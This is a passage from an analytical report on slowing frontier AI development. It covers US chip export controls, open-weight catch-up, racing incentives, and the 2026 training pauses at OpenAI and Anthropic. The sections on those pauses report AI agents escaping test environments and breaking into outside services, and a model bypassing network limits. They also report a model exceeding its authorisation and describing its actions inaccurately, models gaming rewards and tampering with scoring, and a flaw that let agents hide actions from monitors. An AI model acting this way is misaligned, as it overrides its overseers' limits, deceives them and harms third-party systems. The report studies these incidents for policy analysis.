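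Both sides cite DeepSeek. Chatham House says DeepSeek's success shows that limits on compute didn't stop a Chinese company from competing. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* attributes the success partly to failures in how the United States carried out the early controls. Since DeepSeek trained on chips that the first rules allowed, its success is weak evidence about what a tighter limit would have done. CSIS still concludes that the controls can at best slow China. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* draws the same lesson from the Cold War, when Western export controls delayed adversaries in acquiring technology but didn't stop them.

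ChinaTalk expects the new rule to delay the growth of China's frontier compute by about six months. Rented chips make up about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. For every ten percentage points of this rented compute the rule blocks, China falls a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028.

That share depends on how much the rule covers, how many licences officials approve and how much compute leaks through anyway. One simple way to combine these is to multiply them:

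share stopped = share covered × share refused a licence × share that doesn't leak

Suppose the rule covers 90% of rented compute, officials refuse licences for 80% of that, and a quarter of the refused compute leaks anyway. The rule then stops 54% of rented compute, for a delay of about six months. If half leaks, it stops 36%, and the delay falls to about four months. These inputs are invented, but large leaks have happened before. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and American officials have confirmed a criminal investigation. The company is suspected of diverting chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

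The six-month delay applies to compute, and ChinaTalk expects a smaller effect on capabilities. Chinese companies can learn from what American ones have already done, steal their models or use distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger one's output. American companies are trying to prevent distillation, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes their efforts and the new rule as a combined threat to Chinese developers.

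The controls may also become less effective by making China more self-reliant. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model on Huawei chips. Even before the November rule, the Chinese government had withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 H200s while urging companies to buy Chinese chips. A scholar who advises the government told The Straits Times that the controls were "a window period to grow ourselves".

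Unlike an asteroid, which can't adapt when it is pushed, China can respond to US export controls by turning to domestic chipmakers, though their factories can't yet meet demand. SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, is working at 98% of capacity, and some buyers wait more than a year for the latest chips. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that the controls' effect will depend on how strictly officials enforce them and how much domestic manufacturers can produce. If those manufacturers catch up, lifting the controls won't restore China's dependence on American chips.

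### When followers aren't restrained

A measure that slows only closed models may eventually stop slowing the frontier, because open-weight models can catch up. The open-weight lag is the time between when a capability first appears in a closed model and when it appears in one anyone can download. Kapoor and Narayanan put it at only months. Jin and colleagues cite Stanford University's finding that the performance gap between open and closed models on some tests narrowed from 8% to 1.7%. Models with similar scores on those tests may still differ on harder work.

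Suppose open-weight developers are six months behind and a government slows only closed developers, by 20%. If the open-weight developers kept their speed, they would catch up in 30 months, and the measure would then no longer slow the best available AI. With a 10% slowdown, catching up would take five years.

Followers probably couldn't keep that speed, because they rely partly on copying and slow down when there is less to copy. They also need chips. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times considers start-ups such as Moonshot, which publishes the open-weight Kimi models, especially vulnerable to the rental rule because they may have to rent computing power from larger competitors.

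But restricting chips may make developers more willing to publish. Jin and colleagues looked at how often programmers copied language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, average weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. They interpret this as a shift towards AI that foreign governments can't cut off. The timing doesn't prove that the controls caused the shift, since popular new models could have had the same effect and China's government was already promoting open-source software before the controls.

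*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained. American restraint could therefore leave more of the world using Chinese models, at least until a chip shortage affected the next generation.

### Does alarm make governments race?

Governments may respond to the danger by speeding up. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom* argues that a moderately alarmed government could be more dangerous than one that is barely paying attention. A government that hardly thinks about superintelligence may still slow AI to protect jobs or children. A government that fully understands the danger may seek a treaty. A government between these two sees superintelligence mainly as a decisive weapon, so it treats China as the threat and tries to build the weapon first.

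The post's main historical example is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. It failed even though governments recognised how dangerous nuclear weapons were, because each put its own security first. The post also warns that an AI disaster wouldn't necessarily help the case for restraint. If people blamed terrorists or China instead of the AI, they might want more powerful AI for protection.

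The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured the post's curve of danger against alarm, which reflects its author's judgement. American policy since 2022 gives the argument some support, because the government has tried to slow AI in China while speeding it up at home. A government can believe that AI is dangerous enough to restrict and still conclude that only its rivals should face restrictions.

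One reply is that nobody would win the race. Tegmark calls it a "suicide race", because a country that builds superintelligence it can't control loses along with everyone else. Keep the Future Human argues for building controllable AI tools instead of general-purpose systems that could replace people, and claims that giving up those systems would strengthen national security. These arguments will persuade a government only if it already thinks that losing control is likely, and they do little to reassure one that mainly fears a rival with better weapons.

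In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan questions whether China is in the same AI race as the United States. He says some Chinese companies talk about building human-level AI, but the country's policymakers and industry as a whole focus more on making models efficient, spreading their use and putting AI into machines. If he is right, a mild American slowdown would be less risky. However, Chan attributes these priorities partly to China's shortage of compute and capital, so they could change if either became easier to get.

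Governments can also restrain themselves for reasons of national security. The post cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. It describes this route as fragile for AI, because restraint could fail if either side believed the other had a secret project or thought its own data centres could be protected from attack.

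Governments need less alarm to adopt a mild measure than to impose a halt. Concern about jobs might be enough to pass a tax on AI, even if the government isn't persuaded that superintelligence is near. That could avoid the dangerous middle of the curve, but the tax would probably target the use of AI more than its development.

### Systems already in use change the problem

AI systems already in use change the conditions under which a government tries to slow their successors, whereas an asteroid stays the same object from one year to the next.

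Some AI models can't be withdrawn once released. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that Chinese rules on AI services give the government no power to recall copies of open-weight models held abroad. A developer can, however, shut off a model that people reach only through its servers. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the US government sent Anthropic a letter in 2026 requiring it to get a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. The company couldn't check users' nationalities at short notice, so it disabled the affected models for everyone.

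That shows that a government can quickly cut off access to a closed model. The cutoff can also affect people the rule doesn't target, as when American users lost access under a rule about foreigners. And withdrawing a model doesn't erase what people have already made with it, including output that another developer could use for distillation.

Models also become more useful after their developers publish them, in ways that a cap on training runs wouldn't stop. Jin and colleagues compared official open-weight models with versions that other people had trained further. In every size class, the best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the original on standard tests, although the advantage was smaller for large models. Better software also helps. For example, the free program vLLM processes two to four times as many requests on the same hardware without making users wait longer. Developers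 can also give an old model new tools or let it work for longer on each problem.

Jin and colleagues also cite an estimate that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold in about two years. Some of that fall came from training newer, smaller models, so a limit on research would have slowed it somewhat. But as running AI gets cheaper, the same number of chips can do more work, including research on better AI.

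If a measure restricts development but not sales, companies keep earning the revenue that pays for this research. They could save the money and spend it when the measure ends. Users' growing dependence on the products could also make even a mild measure harder to tighten.

AI now does part of AI research. How much it does depends on the measure. AI may write most of a company's code while progress barely speeds up, if choosing experiments and waiting for results take most of the time. Another measure is the share of research compute that goes to AI systems. The share OpenAI uses for AI coding quickly rose a hundredfold, but this doesn't show how much faster its research went.

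A simple calculation shows why the share matters. Suppose AI does a share s of the research work almost instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. Then:

pace of research = 1 / (1 − s)

If AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast. At 75% it goes four times as fast, and at 90% ten times. To bring the pace back to its old level, a government would have to cut it by the same percentage as AI's share of the work, so by 50%, 75% or 90%. Anthropic's staff report a fourfold productivity gain, which is probably too high and would correspond to a share of 75%. This calculation leaves out the time that experiments take and the chips they need, so it probably overstates the speed-up.

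In 2026, AI agents also acted beyond what their developers had authorised. A regulator may therefore have to plan for reactions from AI systems as well as from the companies that build them.

### Why AI may be easier to stop than an asteroid

An asteroid keeps moving if everyone does nothing, whereas frontier AI advances only while people pay for chips and electricity, run experiments and decide to train the next model. Grace's essay starts from this difference and proposes averting disaster by not building the dangerous machine. If its builders stopped, progress would stop without any outside force, and even a partial reduction in their effort would slow it directly.

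The number of people who would have to agree is also fairly small, because a few companies lead frontier development and a few suppliers make the chips it depends on. Developers can explain what they are building, report their concerns and warn one another of dangers. A company might refuse to slow down alone yet accept a rule that also binds its competitors, as in Grace's game where each player does best by copying the other. Tegmark similarly argued in 2023 that competition prevented company leaders from pausing, even though several had spoken publicly about the danger.

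An agreement between rivals would still need checks that don't rely on trust. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes equipment meant to prove narrow claims, such as that a group of chips is running models rather than training them, without revealing the models or the data. Amodo is testing a system on one rack of Nvidia chips, and has a commercial interest in the idea because it builds this equipment.

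Another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team try to defeat its checks and publish the results, including the failures. Success on a few racks wouldn't show that the equipment could monitor a country's data centres if its government were determined to cheat. But the two sides could test and improve it together before either had to slow down, and exchange information about what they were doing while the agreement lasted.

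## What happened when companies and governments slowed AI work?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their most advanced training, for periods ranging from 11 days to at least six weeks. Both chose to do so themselves, usually after an AI system had gone beyond the limits of a test or training run. Their experience shows that developers can stop and restart frontier work, and that they find real faults in the meantime. It is much weaker evidence that the frontier as a whole slowed down.

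### A request and a promise

The open letter of March 2023 asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but no leading developer announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next month that the company wasn't training GPT-5, but he was describing its existing plans. Outsiders can't tell a company that has paused from one that is between two large training runs. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

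Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company now promises safeguards, published safety evaluations and explanations of how it is handling risk. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes Anthropic's reasoning, which was about what happens if one developer pauses while the others continue.

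Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than it looked, because the company had always reserved the right to revise it if competitors made no similar promise. Anthropic did pause some training six months after dropping the pledge, but it no longer has a public, written threshold at which it must stop regardless of what its rivals do.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also broke into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from doing research that let them run code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training,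 a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that smaller runs continued in the meantime so that researchers could study the models' behaviour and check the new safeguards. In August, OpenAI also paused many jobs involving Astra, its next flagship model, after early tests suggested that the model might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. Engineers had to move each job to a more secure system before resuming it, and they prioritised safety research.

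OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The hold lasted 39 days if it began on 20 July, when the company traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold at the start of September.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, six days after the restart. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 graphics chips. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but the runs it held back longest were for later versions. Much of any lost progress would therefore be in models the public hadn't yet seen.

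The new safeguards may have slowed OpenAI's progress more than the two-week pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, so with the same number of chips, the company can do about 17% less of the monitored work. If all its research needed this monitoring and its compute grew 3.3-fold a year, it would fall about eight weeks behind its old schedule and stay there. If half the research needed it, the gap would be about four weeks. These are rough upper estimates, since OpenAI could take the chips from another use. Monitoring is closer to a gradual slowdown measure than the pause was, because it uses compute continuously, in an amount that rises and falls with how much monitoring is done.

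The second pause began in September. On the 20th, a research model in training got past a network restriction and reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had designed the system to work offline. A monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company then stopped all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any inference in which they could use tools.

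OpenAI paused its frontier model training for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI didn't announce it until 23 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved from one system to another and reached the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that they found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave models a limited connection. OpenAI fixed the flaws and intends to train its frontier models without internet access until it considers its safeguards good enough.

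OpenAI had become much faster at noticing trouble. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that before the Hugging Face attack, the company's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand what it meant until July. In September the first warning took 15 minutes. Staff were slower to respond. The company's August rules expected them to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this was such an alert, they missed that target by about two hours.

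The work done during the summer pause also hadn't prevented another breakout. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

Even so, the September pause is good evidence that a pause achieves most when dangerous capabilities are close. OpenAI found the escape routes by using agents that could escape, and much weaker models would probably have missed many of them. The evidence comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its pauses were worthwhile.

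### A shelved model and a cheaper one

While the September pause was still in force, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Astra was a different model from the one that had reached the chatbot. In tests, it sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and described its actions inaccurately, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

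Within days, OpenAI released a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives the company's own results. GPT-6.1 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on a coding test at about a fifth of the cost, and came within 2.1 percentage points of it on a computer-use test. It tried to get around warnings in 23.5% of tests, compared with 17.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 64.4% for the previous Sol.

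OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra, which it had released in early September, and not with the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so the launch didn't give the public the shelved model's abilities. It did make abilities close to the existing frontier much cheaper. That speeds up AI's spread and may also help research, because a developer can run about five times as many AI agents for the same money.

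Shelving a model doesn't necessarily slow development either. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes delaying a release from pacing, because capabilities can keep growing inside the company. OpenAI's decision covered the public release, and three days later the company resumed internal use of its frontier models. It probably lost some revenue and learned less from users, but there is no sign that it stopped work on a successor.

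### Anthropic's pauses and its delayed model

Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had become the second leading lab to disclose a training pause. On 30 July, Anthropic had described three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

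Anthropic stopped outside organisations' cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it also paused reinforcement learning in its riskier training environments, the simulated settings where a model attempts tasks and receives scores. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says the company used the time to build a monitor that detects attempts to escape. Most of this training had resumed by that date, but some environments were still awaiting human review and others a better version of the monitor.

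The same post describes earlier stoppages that had attracted less attention. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it banned changes to its training environments for about a month, found problems in more than a tenth of them, and fixed those before using them again. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before resuming its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

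Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or could cheat, to see what effect faulty environments have. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Several of the company's released models behaved much better in the same cybersecurity simulations. This supports spending time on fixing environments, but it doesn't show that training had to stop for the repairs. The repairs may also have made later training more productive, in which case the April freeze could have sped up progress overall.

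On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's longest delay. Anthropic had planned to start pre-training its next flagship model in November but would now wait until January, a delay he put at at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. No incident had prompted the delay. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of safety than it could yet meet. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were joining them.

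Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up for part of the delay. He also said Anthropic would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. Of the company measures, this delay is the closest to an adjustable slowdown, although Anthropic alone decides what counts as enough progress.

### Would a pause show up in the data?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rises by about 15 points a year. If a stop halted all progress and nobody caught up afterwards, it would lower the index by the following amounts:

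| Length of stop | Points lost |
|---|---|
| 11 days | 0.5 |
| 2 weeks | 0.6 |
| 6 weeks | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 7.5 |

Two editions of Epoch's tables give OpenAI's o1 model scores of 142.3 and 142.7. A two-week stop would reduce progress by little more than that 0.4-point difference, which is a routine revision to one old score. Epoch has also published two estimates of the recent trend, 14 and 15 points a year, and after a year the gap between them is larger than the effect of a two-week stop. The real pauses probably had smaller effects than those in the table, because much research continued.

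The best score on the index rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months later. That is close to the usual pace, but it is weak evidence of how the pauses affected progress, because OpenAI had probably done most of Astra's training before the pauses began. Their effect would appear in later models, mixed with the effects of everything else that had changed by then.

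A mild slowdown would be hard to detect even if it lasted. Suppose new frontier models typically score within 2 points of the trend. A 10% slowdown would leave the index 1.5 points below the trend after a year, so the shortfall would take about 16 months to exceed 2 points. By then, late chip deliveries or a disappointing research idea could explain it just as well as a deliberate slowdown.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Records like those Larsen and Dean propose would show whether research compute fell during a pause or only moved to other experiments. If companies also filed their planned training dates in advance, auditors could compare them with the actual dates. Anthropic came closest to this by giving both the original and new months for its delayed model. But a run that starts six weeks late may use better algorithms, so its results may arrive less than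 six weeks late. If the delay lasts beyond January, its effects may not appear until the second half of 2027, according to a Yahoo Finance analysis cited in UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

Another approach would be to compare a company that paused with one that didn't. If the pause mattered, the gap between their models should change. The summer of 2026 is a poor test because OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back some training in August.

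Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using a more precise measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. He wants labs to track it and agree not to pass a given score until they can monitor such models properly. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures as about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its newest models. Perplexity as usually defined can't fall below 1, so these figures must use another scale.

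OpenAI's models have improved by about 0.03 a year on that scale, so a two-week stop would reduce the improvement by about 0.001. A company might be able to measure such a small difference by testing its models on the same large collection of text. Comparing companies would be harder because, as Pachocki accepts, they calculate the figure differently. He also concedes that methods for improving a model's reasoning can make it more capable without changing its score.

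### Can one company's restraint slow the others?

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company that pauses alone may lose its place at the frontier while its rivals carry on, leaving the world no safer. As a result, they say, companies move faster than any of them thinks is wise, even if they all act in good faith. The researchers examine who could decide to slow down, without calling for a slowdown themselves, and find that outside evaluators can warn a company but can't stop it.

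Financial commitments also make it harder for the companies to slow down. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. If the company paid that sum evenly over ten years, it would owe about $1 billion a week whether or not it was training anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that investors have put their money on fast development and won't let the companies slow down.

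This argument rests on incentives whose strength the paper doesn't measure. The contracts give companies more reason to resist a halt than to resist moving their compute to other work. A company that pauses a training run can use the same chips to serve customers, test its safeguards or run smaller experiments, and both OpenAI and Anthropic did some of this. A cap that shifted compute towards customers could bring in revenue to pay for the contracts.

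Investors also took Anthropic's delay calmly. Its shares, listed on 19 November, rose 16% on the day Amodei announced the delay. But a broker recommended the shares that same day and they joined a major stock index, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, thinks slowing down could benefit the labs financially, because each more capable model costs far more than the last. Anthropic's delay was only six weeks, though, and investors might react very differently to a delay of a year.

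When leading AI companies slow down, they can also slow the companies that follow them. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers couldn't learn from American work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less new work to learn from.

If American labs held back new models for six months longer, Chinese labs would have six months' less progress to copy, so the gap between them might hardly change. According to ChinaTalk, limits on American research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. This applies when the leading American labs slow down together. If only one pauses, followers can still learn from the others, and its closest rivals lose very little.

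### Attempts to slow down together

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement employees signed in July, says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One version has 1,171 signatories. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

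By mid-August, with OpenAI's largest run on hold, the technology writer M. G. Siegler thought the AI race looked half paused. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), he compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. But no formal agreement barred AI companies from overtaking one another. The pauses overlapped because OpenAI and Anthropic had both discovered incidents in July.

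On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation. The four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman agreed with Amodei, Musk posted that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details needed work.

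The practical commitments were much smaller than the endorsements. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI promised to match it. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but point out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei used as a model, can order a bank to stop doing something. Evaluators who can only observe and report don't slow anything themselves. Amodei also accepted that democracies can slow down only so much while they feel they must stay ahead of China, and he thought the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely.

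Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down, and President Trump was sceptical of the idea. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. None of these measures limits how fast the companies develop AI, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for sharing information with China about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments. These could make a later agreement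 easier to reach, but neither government committed to slowing any AI work.

Competition law may also be an obstacle. If competitors agreed among themselves to slow down, a court might treat the agreement as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid this problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest starting with a contract that, like many treaties, takes effect only when enough labs have signed, so that no company has to stop first. The contract would let an independent supervisor stop a training run or a release, and would probably raise the same competition question. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions.

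By the end of November, Amodei was asking for legislation. In his second essay, he proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days at first before using a much stronger new model to help build its successors, a shorter version of the AI Futures Project's nine-month delay. For pacing in general, he prefers limits on capability to limits on compute. Companies would be banned from training or using models above a certain capability level until those models had suitable safeguards. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied by proposing a flexible ceiling on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improved. They didn't say what role the government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

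In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Others suspect Anthropic of self-interest. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused the company in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would suit it. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this explanation because companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, whereas AI regulation has become a prominent political issue.

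### A pause on data-centre connections

Texas paused approvals for connecting data centres to its electricity grid. Such a pause affects frontier AI development much less directly than stopping a training run. Data centres that already have power keep running, so the pause could hardly affect a model that companies were training in 2026. If it lasted, it could delay the compute for later models, unless developers built in other states or generated their own electricity. It would also hold back data centres that only serve customers rather than train models.

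### Which of these slowed the frontier?

The table gives a judgement on each episode, assuming for the last column that companies didn't make up the lost time afterwards.

| Episode | Gradual? | Reversible? | Likely effect on frontier development |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 letter | No, it asked for a full stop | Yes, after six months | None visible |
| OpenAI's summer pause | The stop was sudden, the restart gradual | Yes | Up to a few weeks at one company |
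| Anthropic's training environments | Partly; it covered only the riskier ones | Yes | Unknown, probably small |
| OpenAI's September pause | No | Yes | At most 11 days at one company |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's shelving | No | Yes | Little direct effect |
| Anthropic's delayed model | Partly; smaller research continued | Yes, and Anthropic can extend it | Up to six weeks at one company, or more if extended |
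| The Texas grid pause | No for new connections | The rule is, the lost construction time isn't | None soon, possibly some later |

The companies' pauses were easy to reverse because they kept their chips, staff and models. That also makes such pauses unreliable, because a company can restart whenever it likes, even if it is too soon. OpenAI resumed training three weeks before it told the public.

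OpenAI's two training pauses add up to at most 25 days. Averaged over a year, that is a slowdown of about 7% at one company, similar to a mild slowdown measure. But the length of each pause depended on what had gone wrong and how long it took to fix, rather than on a decision about how much slowdown was enough. A developer that failed to notice its own incidents would not have paused.
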